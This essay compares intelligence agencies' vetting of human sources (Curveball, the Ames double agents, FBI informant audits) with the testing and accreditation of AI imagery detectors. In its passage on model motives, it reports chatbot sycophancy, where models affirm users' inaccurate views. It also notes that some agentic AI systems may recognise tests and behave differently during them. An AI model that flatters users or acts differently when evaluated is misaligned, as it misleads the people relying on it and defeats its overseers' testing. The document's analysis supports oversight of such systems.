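The case officer cannot see the clerk's motives any more than an engineer can read meaning into a list of weights. He does not know whether the clerk is loyal, and controlled sources have deceived experienced officers, so his personal assurance is worth less than the objection suggests. But much of what he does requires no access to the clerk's mind. If the clerk moved to the pensions office in March, asking "Where do you work now?" is enough to reveal that his access has lapsed, which his record would not show.

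Another answer is that the developers know which images they trained the network on, who labelled them, how they chose the threshold and how the network performed on each type of terrain. If they write this down in the construction model that Schmidt and Blatt recommend, the record resembles the case officer's file on the clerk's background, access and known weaknesses. They can also catch the equivalent of the clerk's move to the pensions office. If the satellite's operator changes the way it processes images, a simple automatic check can warn that new images no longer resemble the training set, and engineers can build that check without understanding the network.

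The developers mostly know about the model in general. They can say how often it is wrong in this kind of place, but usually not why it flagged this warehouse. The case officer can try to answer both questions. He can ask about this shipment and these crates, and discover that the colleague was on leave that week. The difference is one of degree, because developers can also investigate a single detection. They can cover part of the image and see whether the score falls, or run the model on last year's image of the same building. A case officer cannot test what the clerk would have reported if one conversation had not happened. The developers' tests show which part of the image the score depends on, but somebody still has to judge whether that part has anything to do with missiles. An engineer or imagery specialist can judge this for a crane, but perhaps nobody can for a faint texture in the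 roof.

Some human sources have no one who can answer for them in this way. The case officer has never met the colleague who saw the crates. When a foreign service runs the source and passes on only its conclusions, the receiving service may have no one who can ask about anything. Such reports are the closest human equivalent of an opaque detection. Anyone arguing from precedent would do better to rely on them than on the clerk, provided they treat machine detections with the same caution that a sensible analyst applies to these reports.

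The earlier calculation can be extended to estimate the value of questioning the clerk. Suppose that asking him about this report would expose four out of five cases in which he would have reported a launch site whether or not there was one, and would not wrongly discredit him when he was honest. If he passes, the 5 per cent chance of such a report falls to about 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio rises from 13 to about 30, and the analyst's estimate rises from 12 to about 23 per cent. Developers who could catch the same share of bad detections by testing the model in snow and checking its inputs would improve her estimate by the same amount without explaining anything. A controlled source whose service had prepared his story well would also pass the officer's questions, and if that were the only danger, the estimate would stay at 12 per cent.

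## Case records: compartmented sources who were false, and the part motive played

The 5 per cent chance that a source would report a launch site regardless of what was on the ground was an assumption, and no intelligence service publishes the real figure. A few official inquiries into compartmented sources whose reports proved false are public. The investigators reconstructed what analysts knew about the source, who could have checked him and whether anybody did. Line 1 of the argument assumes that such checking happens.

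### Curveball

Early in 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany began to claim that Iraq had several mobile units for making biological weapons agents, and that one had started work as early as 1997. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which issued almost 100 reports from them by September 2001. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball.

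Analysts received long technical descriptions from Curveball, who claimed to have worked on the project. At first they were careful, writing in December 2000 that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 the caution was gone. In a joint National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, and described Curveball as a credible defector. They apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a minister would naturally have taken "credible" as a judgment on the man.

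The multiple sources were Curveball, who supplied about 100 reports, and three others who supplied one each. One was another asylum seeker, who recanted in October 2003. Another had come to the Pentagon through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. By May 2002 the CIA and a foreign service had judged him a fabricator. The Pentagon's service issued a notice saying so but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the source from a text that did not identify him. By July they were using the report again.

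Besides withholding Curveball's name, the BND would not let the Americans question him. It claimed that he would refuse to speak to them, and it had told them several times that he spoke no English. In January 2003 the CIA was still asking for a record of the questions and his answers. Some CIA officers knew that he was a difficult source, because early in 2001 the BND had told them that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The CIA's biological-weapons analysts heard about this, but analysts at other agencies did not.

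The BND could check him face to face. The Pentagon's service had no access to him, and it did not try to look into his background or press the Germans for more, though it could have. Its officials thought of themselves as a "conduit" and believed that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and whether the equipment would work, but not whether he had ever held the job he described. American contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked, but this was little evidence that his account was true, because a competent engineer could have drawn a working design whether or not Iraq had built one.

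The CIA's operations officers collected better evidence. An officer on loan from the Pentagon met Curveball in May 2000 and noticed that he was badly hungover and spoke excellent English. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that it believed much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. According to the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the BND, a German representative told him that autumn that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his reports, and that the German service would deny this in public.

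In December one of that division's officers argued with a CIA weapons analyst about Curveball. The officer said that nobody had vetted him, that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time, and that it had fallen off once he had the right to stay in Germany. She added that the evidence that seemed to support him showed only that he had been to certain places, not that he knew what went on there. The analyst answered that his information was detailed and technically accurate and that another source agreed with it. The official who had called the meeting thought the analyst knew the case best and deferred to her.

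Analysts should have given a satellite image more weight than either argument. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a wall blocked the path Curveball's trailers supposedly used at one site. Analysts set the image aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites, but the same reasoning could have dismissed any image that contradicted him.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim about mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. The Senate intelligence committee and the Silberman-Robb Commission, the two main American inquiries, traced the claim mostly to Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. McLaughlin, then the deputy director of central intelligence, has denied knowing before the speech that the material came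 from a likely fabricator. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin.

Investigators discredited Curveball's story once they could work in Iraq. His former supervisors told them that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project had begun. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers. In March 2004 CIA officers finally questioned him, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA and the Pentagon's service then recalled all his reports.

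Curveball's false reporting made the American agencies' whole judgment on biological weapons wrong, and the error spread to their judgment on chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes an analyst who said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence". The inquiries into the intelligence could not settle whether the war would have happened without him.

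It is also unclear how much of the falsehood was Curveball's. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior BND officials say that he never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so, and that they warned the Americans. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, questioned him after the war and found that the liaison reports had left out significant detail. He had described a liquid slurry, which keeps for less time than dried agent and is a poor choice for a stockpile. The Iraq Inquiry, the public inquiry under Sir John Chilcot that reported in 2016, quotes Lord Butler's earlier review, which concluded that Britain's main evidence for recent stocks of biological agent would not have existed if MI6 had been able to question him from 2000. Some of the 5 per cent is therefore due to errors by the people who pass reports along.

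Face-to-face questioning had mixed results with Curveball. The CIA needed only a few questions about a wall to discredit him, but the Germans had debriefed him for more than a year while his reports kept coming. Employment and travel records discredited his story more than any interview did, and investigators could use them only because he had made claims about his own life.

### The report that the experts did not see

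On 11 September 2002 MI6 issued a report that Iraq had sped up its production of chemical and biological agents. A second report followed on 23 September. MI6 labelled both "A new source on trial with direct access" and sent them to a handful of very senior readers. It told the prime minister, Tony Blair, and others that it expected much more from the same source, as the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* records.

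The words "on trial" were accurate, and MI6's chief, Sir Richard Dearlove, also told Blair in person that the source was unproven. But he described the source's potential importance in the same briefing, and the government was about to publish a dossier on Iraq's weapons. On the day of the first report, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which approves British intelligence assessments, discussed a draft of the dossier. According to minutes quoted in the Iraq Inquiry (2016), members wanted it to convey "accurately but dramatically" the rising concern about Iraq, and to emphasise recent intelligence. The new report, which described production in the past few weeks, gave the drafters what they needed.

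MI6 withheld the report itself, as well as the source's name, from the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), the defence ministry's analysts. Dr Brian Jones, who ran its branch for nuclear, biological and chemical matters, came back from leave six days before publication and found his staff worried about the draft. He wrote to his managers that he had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued to produce chemical agents since 1998, although he thought it probably had. His managers told him that a report he could not see justified the wording. An analyst normally has to trust an unseen source, but Jones also had to trust other people's reading of that source's report.

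Dearlove's reason was that the first months of a new case are dangerous for the source, so as few people as possible should know he existed. Butler's review accepted the need for care but concluded, in a passage the Iraq Inquiry quotes, that it was wrong to keep such an important report from the experts who could have judged it. MI6's own technical staff had taken a preliminary view that the service should issue the report. Jones's branch had the wider knowledge to judge whether the chemistry and the factories made sense, and MI6 lost that help in assessing its new source. The JIC had no reason to know that MI6 had left the experts out.

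According to the Iraq Inquiry, the staff who drafted the assessments and most members of the JIC did not know the details of the sourcing chains, or that little of what "reliable" sources supplied was first-hand. Sir John Scarlett, the committee's chairman, told the inquiry that his staff were not "clear how many lines of reporting there were", which anyone needs to know before treating agreement between reports as confirmation.

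After the invasion, MI6 officers found the person who had supposedly supplied the new source's information, and he denied it. The Iraq Inquiry records that the service withdrew both reports in July 2003 and that Dearlove told the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies about the withdrawal. According to the descriptor, the source had direct access, but the information had come through a chain of people, and MI6 had not tested the person at the far end.

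The government had already decided in the spring of 2002, without any new intelligence, to act more forcefully against Iraq, so the report did not start the policy. But it gave the dossier's drafters confidence that Iraq was producing these weapons at the time, and the public read a stronger claim than the evidence supported. The dossier's better-known claim, that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes, came separately from an established source who quoted named sub-sources, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. MI6 withdrew that report in 2004.

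British officials had one chance to test their sources before the war. They gave United Nations inspectors about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites. The inspectors visited seven of these, examined part of another and surveyed one more with ground-penetrating radar. They found relevant material at two sites, engines for an illegal missile at one and old nuclear documents at the other. One source's leads matched the findings reasonably well, and the other sources' leads produced nothing. Engineers test a detector in much the same way, by sending someone to look. Yet nobody formally reassessed the quality of the intelligence. Those involved presumed that it was right and blamed the empty sites on Iraqi concealment and weak inspections, much as the Americans had explained away the wall.

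### Sources the CIA knew or suspected were controlled

In the Aldrich Ames case, the CIA passed on reports from sources it already knew were false. Besides selling names, Ames gave the KGB finished intelligence reports and told it how the CIA validated its agents. Soviet and later Russian officers could therefore send material through sources they controlled, knowing what the CIA already believed and how it would check.

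To readers, the resulting reports looked like sensitive human intelligence on subjects such as Soviet weapons research. The CIA's rules allowed its officers to distribute information from double agents if they clearly warned the reader, but in these cases they gave no clear warning. The compartments that hid the sources' names also hid what their handlers thought of them.

Officers in the CIA division that handled Soviet sources were best placed to check them. They had done so, at least in part, but omitted the result from the descriptor. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that intelligence sources blamed a handful of reports officers, one of whom, by then retired, accounted for 16 cases. A controlled source can provide true information, and an officer who believes he can tell true from false may think a warning would only make readers discard good material. Even if he is right about a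 particular report, by omitting the warning he makes a decision that belongs to the reader.

The damage assessment that followed Ames's arrest in February 1994 revealed the practice. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995), the director of central intelligence, called it the most troubling of the new findings. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995) reported figures he released that December. The CIA had sent policymakers 35 reports from sources it knew were Soviet double agents without properly saying so, and had improperly distributed another 60 from sources it only suspected of being double agents. Three of the 95 reports went to the president.

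The senators who oversaw the CIA doubted that this was the full extent of the problem, because the agency had not fully reviewed every such report and the State Department had not taken part in its survey of readers. The cost is also disputed. Senator Arlen Specter believed the material had inflated American estimates of Soviet military strength and might have wasted billions of dollars on weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon on the word of one Russian spy. Deutch said the reports could have influenced programmes worth billions, but that any measurable effect was marginal. His team found no major case in which Moscow had manoeuvred American or NATO arms negotiators into a concession they would otherwise have refused.

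The CIA's inspector general held 12 officers responsible, 11 of whom had already retired. Deutch wrote that he would have dismissed two of the 12 if they had still worked for him.

Unlike Curveball, whom nobody had properly vetted, this source was vetted, but the result did not reach the person relying on the source. The same could happen with a model if a test team learned that a classifier marks snow-covered fields as launch sites, while the analyst still saw only a score of 0.94.

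### Penkovsky, and the successes nobody hears about

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, worked for the CIA and MI6 from April 1961 until the KGB arrested him in October 1962. Case officers questioned him at length in London and Paris, and in Moscow he photographed thousands of pages of secret documents. American analysts received the documents under the code word Ironbark and his own observations under Chickadee. Few analysts knew his name, and someone unfamiliar with the arrangement could have taken him for two sources. During the Cuban missile crisis, the missile manuals he had copied helped analysts recognise the sites in aerial photographs and estimate how soon the missiles would be ready to fire.

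He was hard to assess. He wanted recognition badly enough to pose in the uniforms of a British and an American colonel, and he proposed planting small nuclear charges around Moscow. Some Western counterintelligence officers later suspected that he had been under Soviet control, though most of their colleagues disagreed. Analysts could rely on him because so much of his material was documents, such as missile manuals, whose contents they could compare with photographs without having to judge his character.

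The public knows about Penkovsky because the Soviet Union tried him in open court and executed him. A source who is never caught normally leaves no public record, because his service has to protect him, his family and the method of reaching him. Governments order inquiries after failures, so the cases with published detail are mostly failures. Some failures are missing too, because a source controlled by the other side who is never unmasked still counts as a success in the files. Published cases therefore can't show what proportion of compartmented sources are false, though they are better evidence of how sources fail.

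Butler's review comes closer to a count because it covered all of MI6's main lines of reporting on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons, good and bad. These are the results as of July 2004.

| Line of reporting | State after post-war checks |
|---|---|
| Established source with high-level contacts in Baghdad | Accurate on some key issues, second-hand on weapons production and stocks |
| Established source quoting a new sub-source | Serious doubt about the sub-source |
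| New source on trial | Reports withdrawn |
| A third established source | Still regarded as reliable |
| A fourth established source | Still regarded as reliable |
| Foreign service's source on mobile factories | Reports on recent production seriously flawed |

Three of the six lines had failed, but Western services had unusually poor access to the subject, so the proportion can't be carried over to other countries. It matters more that the third and fourth established sources had given a less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons than the sources who later came under doubt. The alarming reports had more influence in 2002, and readers accept a source more readily when he supplies what they are looking for.

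### Why people spy, and what it does to their reports

Intelligence officers sum up the usual reasons for spying as money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, former CIA case officer Mulligan (2026) calls these the classic pillars of recruitment. Most sources have more than one of these motives, and each biases their reports in a direction that an experienced reader can partly predict.

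A source who works for money has a reason to keep reporting. The risk of fabrication is greatest when he loses access, because admitting the loss would end his income. Mulligan lists loss of access, fear of being dropped and the wish for more pay among the reasons why agents fabricate. Other rewards can have the same effect. The CIA concluded that Curveball had probably wanted permanent asylum, and the officer who distrusted him had noticed that he was more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement, which is easier to explain by incentive than by memory.

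Ideology makes people brave but also selective. An exile who wants his government overthrown will notice every sign of a weapons programme and pass over the signs that it has ended, and he may believe everything he reports. MI6 was aware of this risk with the sub-source on whom it relied for much of its reporting on Iraqi production. It included a caution about his links to opposition groups in the source descriptor, but his reports still influenced the assessments.

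Compromise means the source spies because someone has a hold over him, such as evidence of a debt or a crime. He has reason to give as little as possible and to choose items that are true, dull and safe. His omissions can mislead the analyst, who may take the absence of a report about missiles as a sign that there are none. He is also a likely candidate to become a controlled source, because his own government can offer to end his trouble.

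A source driven by ego wants to matter, so he reports rumours as facts and describes acquaintances as close friends. He also hates to admit that he doesn't know something.

The two sources O'Neil and colleagues describe don't fit neatly into any of these types, which makes them more worrying. Both were clever, well placed and highly motivated. Senior analysts loved their reporting, and it went through review without trouble. The two filled gaps with inference, which O'Neil and colleagues don't consider exactly lying, and they were well enough informed that their inferences sounded like knowledge. A search for a liar would have found nothing. Someone would have had to ask which parts of each report they had seen and which they had inferred, but their handlers had little reason to ask while everything was checking out.

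Handlers have motives too, and a case officer whose career depends on a source is a poor judge of that source, even if he doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Deutch's reforms after the Ames case included rewarding CIA officers for the quality of the agents they recruited rather than the number. In Britain, a witness told Butler's review that MI6 had weakened its quality control in the 1990s by putting the officers who checked reports into the same teams as the officers who had to produce them. The chief of MI6 defended the change, but agreed that the service had been under pressure to produce and trying to increase its coverage of Iraq in 2002.

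### How a controlled source earns his record

A controlled source has an intelligence service to work out what analysts will find plausible, which a fabricator has to guess. To make him believable, the service has to let him hand over real secrets. Because this is damaging, it chooses facts that the other side already knows, will soon learn or can't use. Once analysts have given him a good grade for these facts, the service can use him for one false report on a matter where they have nothing to compare it with.

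Analysts most need human sources on matters they cannot check. A photograph can show how many missiles stand in a field, but not what the defence minister intends to do with them. Analysts therefore judge a source by reports they can check, then rely on that record when they can't. Against a careful adversary, the true reports should not change how much analysts suspect the source, as the probability calculation for such a source shows, so the source's reliability grade overstates what they have learned.

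Fabrication used to require unusual talent, which gave some protection against it, but Mulligan argues that artificial intelligence is removing that protection. An agent can give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of his office and his own earlier reports, and ask for something new and plausible. He can also make photographs and documents of a quality that, in Mulligan's account, only an intelligence agency could have provided before. The CIA analyst who defended Curveball relied largely on the detail and technical accuracy of his reporting. A fabricator with a good language model could now produce any amount of detail, so detail is weaker evidence for trusting a human source than it was in 2002, while machines are improving.

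### What a model has in place of a motive

A classifier that marks missile sites has no motive to deceive, since it gains no asylum or money from its reports and loses nothing if it is wrong. It therefore has no reason to build trust with accurate reports on easy cases so that analysts will believe a false report on a hard one. This gives its record an advantage over a spy's. A hostile service that controls a source chooses which of the source's reports analysts will be able to confirm, whereas engineers choose the images on which they test a classifier, and the classifier does not behave differently during testing. That last point holds for a network that turns an image into a score, but it is much less certain for AI systems that plan and act over many steps, some of which may be able to recognise a test.

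Training leaves something like a motive behind, though. Developers commonly train chatbots partly on human ratings. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement whether or not it is correct. Researchers call the result *sycophancy*. O'Neil and colleagues cite a recent study in *Science* that found it widespread in all eleven leading models it covered, which affirmed users' views even when those views were inaccurate. They see this as the counterpart of their own two sources.

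The comparison works well for a chatbot that drafts an assessment but less well for a detector, which gives the same score whoever is using it. Over a longer period, a detector can still learn to produce the results analysts expect if engineers retrain it on their verdicts. Suppose it marks 200 buildings. At 100 of them analysts can see loading cranes, and they confirm 80. The other 100 look like ordinary warehouses. Fifty of these hold missiles, but the analysts find support for only ten and reject the other 90. When the engineers add all the verdicts to the training data, 40 real missile sites are labeled "ordinary warehouse". The retrained detector will agree with the analysts more often, so it will appear to have improved, but it will also have started to miss the sites that people could not have found without it.

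Nobody intended this or lied. Something similar happened to the two human sources, whose handlers presumably showed through their questions and enthusiasm which reports were welcome. The remedy is to label the retraining images using evidence independent of the analysts' impressions, such as a later inspection.

The people who make and sell a model have ordinary motives, such as winning a contract, and they can mislead with a true figure. The invented classifier marked 92 of 100 storage sites and 30 of 1,000 ordinary warehouses. It was right about 1,062 of 1,100 buildings, so its maker could advertise it as 96.5 per cent accurate. In a region where one building in 100 is a storage site, more than three-quarters of its detections would be false. The supplier may also choose the test region, set the threshold and withhold the training images as a trade secret. An agency that accepts those terms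 is in roughly the position the Americans were in with the BND. It has reports and assurances from a partner with a reputation to protect, and no access to whatever produced the reports. Agency officials who have committed a budget to the model are no more neutral than a case officer with a star source.

Copies of a model also share whatever bias its makers gave it, whereas two paid informants in different ministries will seldom exaggerate the same detail. Different models may not err independently either. O'Neil and colleagues mention research from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford on an "artificial hivemind", in which several models' outputs converge.

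These differences make a simple detector easier to trust than a paid informant with the same record, provided whoever tested the detector had nothing to gain from a good result. A chatbot trained on people's approval has less of this advantage, and an analyst who lets it know which answer she hopes for reduces the advantage further.

Because a detector has no motive, its errors are harder to diagnose. An officer who knew that Curveball wanted to stay in Germany could guess which way his reports would lean and when they would stop, and both guesses fitted the facts. An engineer has no comparable clue that a network has come to depend on the texture of a roof. The risk a spy takes is also some evidence of his sincerity, though a controlled source can fake that risk. An adversary can also deceive a detector directly, with decoys on the ground or tampered training images, and the resulting errors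 will serve the adversary even though the detector has no motive for an investigator to find.

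## Audits: how people and models are vetted

The argument for treating an opaque model like the clerk rests on the assumption that competent people have vetted him. Intelligence services keep most of their vetting procedure secret. The FBI, the American federal police force, also works against spies and terrorists, and some of its procedure is public because the Justice Department's internal watchdog has audited how it checks its informants. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019) covers both the rules and the failures. The FBI's rules draw on a 2008 directive that sets common standards for every American agency that collects intelligence from people, so they give some idea of what other services do, though the CIA may do it better or worse.

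### How a service validates a person

Validation begins with an identity check. When the clerk first offers himself, the case officer compares his passport with what he says about his life, and headquarters searches its files, partly to find out whether he has already sold the same story to another service. Volunteers are the hardest to judge. Mulligan writes that many of the most valuable agents walked in, but most people who do so are useless, including the deranged, fabricators and *dangles*. A dangle is someone a hostile service sends in the hope that the other side will recruit him. An embassy usually cannot tell which kind of visitor it has, so it has to expose an officer to all of them.

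The next check is whether the clerk has the access he claims. Other sources can confirm that the transport directorate exists, that he works there and that he sees shipping papers. A surveillance team can follow him to the office, though this is expensive and dangerous in a hostile capital. Mulligan suggests using AI-guided drones to check agents' claims about where they work, whom they meet and how they live.

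Officers then compare the clerk's reports with everything else the service holds. The FBI calls this a production review, which its manual defines as identifying and verifying all of a source's reporting.

The service may also give him an operational test, a task whose proper outcome its officers already know. They might ask the clerk for a shipping schedule they already have from an intercept, or tell only him that an officer will visit a certain café, then watch whether the local security service turns up. Another test is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Ames passed two CIA polygraph examinations while working for the KGB.

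Machines may soon do some of this testing. Mulligan cites a model that used facial movements, gaze and head position to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. If it were 98 per cent accurate for both liars and honest people, and one source in 20 was lying, more than a quarter of the people it marked as liars would be honest. Using it would also make the argument from human sources circular, because the vetting that is supposed to justify relying on opaque detectors would itself rely on one.

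In a counterintelligence review, someone who does not run the source reads the existing file for signs that an adversary controls the source. These signs include secrets that always arrive just after they have lost their value, or a source who takes reckless risks and never gets into trouble.

Services have to repeat this vetting because people change jobs and loyalties. The Attorney General's guidelines require the FBI to review every source at least once a year. A source registered for more than five consecutive years must also have a deeper review every five years, and the head of the field office must approve if the same agent is to keep handling him. The case of James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster who committed murder while he was an FBI informant and fled after his handler tipped him off, did much to shape these rules.

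If a source fails vetting, the intelligence service stops using him and warns other agencies. If he fabricated information, the service should issue a notice and recall his reports. The Pentagon did not recall a fabricator's reports in 2002.

### What auditors found at the FBI

The FBI had 213 people at headquarters working on source validation in February 2010 and 29 in March 2019. Managers had cut posts because they expected budget reductions in 2013, and when the reductions did not come as expected, they gave the posts to the field offices. In May 2019, according to the Inspector General, nearly half of the FBI's long-term sources were waiting for their five-yearly review.

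From July 2017 to August 2018, one supervisor did these reviews alone. She had learned the work on the job, although analysts normally get 13 weeks of formal training, and she told the auditors that one person could not possibly clear the backlog. Her successor, who learned from her, said he was only checking that the annual reports were complete. The FBI then planned to give the job to 18 analysts, who together could have finished 144 reviews a year, but the auditors did not believe this would reduce the backlog significantly.

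The reviews that did take place were shallow. The reviewer read one year of the file in depth, even if the source had been reporting for ten, and ran some database checks. The reviewer also looked at what the source had contributed but did not try to corroborate it. A source could therefore be described as reliable "since 2022" on the basis of a review in which nobody confirmed any of the source's reports.

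Reviewers were also told to record facts and leave out conclusions. One analyst could recommend a polygraph to a handling agent by telephone but could not put the recommendation in the validation report. Several officials said this was because defence lawyers may be entitled to see such documents, and some prosecutors will not call a source to testify if the source's file contains criticism. An official who had to decide whether to keep long-term sources said the limited reports left people like him in a "terrible decision-making position".

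His committee, which included Justice Department lawyers as well as FBI staff, was the most effective check the auditors found. It made 414 decisions between February 2016 and November 2018, and in about a third of them it closed the source or attached a condition, caveat or question. One source it closed was a child sex offender. If the committee would have treated the sources awaiting review the same way, a review would have closed or attached a condition to about one in six of the long-term sources working in 2019. This estimate is crude, since some conditions were minor. More important for the precedent, the committee does not review sources who report on national security or foreign intelligence, and they most resemble the clerk.

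In 2017 the FBI began testing a new process for reviewing its most significant sources, and in February 2018 it extended the process to every field office. The field offices chose which sources to submit, headquarters wrote a report on each, a panel at the field office decided whether to keep the source, and headquarters then agreed or disagreed. The first 718 panels closed 39 sources and kept 679, and headquarters agreed with every decision to keep a source. Some officials suspected that field offices were holding back their troublesome sources and submitting "softballs". The auditors did not investigate whether this was true, but nothing in the process would have prevented it.

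FBI officials replied that length of service was a poor guide to risk and that they had focused their limited staff on the riskiest sources. The auditors accepted this goal but objected that the directorate in charge had abandoned a Justice Department requirement on its own authority.

The auditors examined procedure, so they could not say how many sources were lying, and perhaps nearly all were honest. But in line 1 of the argument, an analyst's trust depends on vetting, and in many cases the vetting was overdue or had confirmed nothing. Analysts who relied on those sources were assuming that their colleagues had vetted them properly. That is a bad habit, and it gives no reason to trust opaque models in the same way.

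### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, for permission to intercept the communications of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The application relied partly on reports from Christopher Steele, a former MI6 officer whom the FBI had paid as a source. It gave the judges a short description of his record but not his name, much as a source descriptor does for an analyst.

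According to the FBI's FISA application, the bureau had corroborated Steele's earlier reporting and used it in criminal proceedings. FBI rules required Steele's handling agent to approve that wording, but nobody had asked him to. The agent later told the Inspector General's investigators that most of the earlier reporting was uncorroborated and that none of it had been used in a criminal case. The Inspector General published these findings in December 2019 in *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation*, which lists 17 significant errors and omissions in the application and its three renewals.

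Early in 2017 the FBI's headquarters unit reviewed Steele's file to validate him as a source. It concluded that he was suitable for further use but that his past criminal reporting was only "minimally corroborated". The remaining renewals kept the original description. In January agents also interviewed the man who had gathered much of Steele's information, and his account differed from Steele's reports on important points. The later renewals stated that the FBI had found this man truthful and cooperative, but omitted that he had contradicted the reports the application relied on.

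The Inspector General found no evidence that the agents who helped prepare the applications had intended to mislead the court, but he did not find their explanations satisfactory. The judges could not have caught the error by reading carefully, because the people who had the information needed to catch it were inside the compartment, as they were when the CIA passed on reports from Soviet double agents.

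### How engineers vet a model

Engineers test a model mainly by giving it cases whose answers they know. Before training, they set aside part of the labelled images, and the model's score on this held-out set estimates how it will do on new ones. Dividing the images at random can make this estimate too high. If a photograph of one depot yields 40 tiles and 30 go into training, the model may recognise the other ten from that depot's roads. Careful engineers hold out whole sites, or better, whole regions and images from later months.

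Testers then break the results down by condition. The invented classifier in the earlier examples marked 92 of 100 known storage sites. Suppose it found 59 of 60 in desert, 28 of 30 in forest and five of ten in towns. The overall rate of 92 per cent would be accurate but of little use to an analyst looking at a town. The rate for towns would also be uncertain, because five out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 24 and 76 per cent. For rare targets, a service may know of only a dozen real sites to divide between training and testing.

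Ordinary warehouses are plentiful, so engineers can measure false alarms much more precisely. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate on such buildings is below about one in 1,000. The clerk, reporting weekly, would need nearly 60 years to file 3,000 reports, and somebody would have to check each one.

The engineers write limits of use based on these results. The limits state which regions, seasons, sensors and image resolutions the tests covered, the threshold for a detection, and the purpose, such as choosing where to point a satellite next.

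Once the model is in service, the engineers compare incoming images with the training set and check a sample of detections against later evidence. Checking detections reveals only false alarms, so to find misses, somebody has to look at buildings the model did not mark. If one building in 100 is a storage site and the model misses 8 per cent of the sites, about one unmarked building in 1,200 is a site, so a random check of several hundred would probably find nothing. Engineers can instead add images of known sites to the stream and see whether the model still marks them. An officer who tested the clerk this way would risk offending him.

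### Accreditation and labels at the imagery agency

*Model accreditation* is a formal decision, based on testing, that a model may be used for a stated task under stated conditions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the American government, announced a pilot programme in 2024 to accredit geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) models, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency hoped to set a government standard for judging the robustness and reliability of computer vision models, which find objects in images.

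Accreditation, according to NGA (2024), "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The examiners look at how a team built and tested its model, much as auditors would look at how the FBI validates its informants. A sound procedure makes a sound model more likely, but the announcement sets no minimum accuracy or maximum rate of false alarms, and it gives analysts no figure to put beside a particular detection. On its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA says that Maven, the military image-recognition programme, has models that meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it publishes no test results with the claim.

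Outside checks are needed more now because companies supply more of the models. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told industry that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch. A campaign to accredit computer vision models ran until 21 July 2026. An agency that buys a finished model needs a contract that gives it the training records and lets it choose the test images.

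The agency also has a new Rapid Capabilities Office, meant to cut purchasing times from years to weeks. Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026) quotes NGA's director, Lieutenant General Bredenkamp, as saying it would "take more acquisition risk to reduce our operational risk". At the FBI, validation rules stayed on paper while the staff to carry them out disappeared, which suggests a problem to watch for at NGA.

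NGA has gone further on labelling, and by June 2025 it was putting a standard frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around some of its products. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Whitworth, said this meant no human hands had touched them, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Software fills in a matrix in the frame that shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the report or did both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions.

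NGA's disclosures identify the origin of an interpretation, as a human source descriptor always would. A reader learns that a machine interpreted the image, but not how often that machine is wrong in that terrain. NGA would not release the full text of the disclosures, so they may contain more. MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection* describes a 2026 request to industry for software that finds changes in the landscape and gives a confidence score with each detection. Such a score helps only if somebody has checked that detections scored at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, which training alone does not guarantee.

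### Retraining as a change of source

The same request includes "continuous AI model improvement". NGA already does this, at least in part. Rear Admiral Baker, its associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision processes an image first, an analyst then interprets it, and the agency feeds the analyst's observations back into its AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*.

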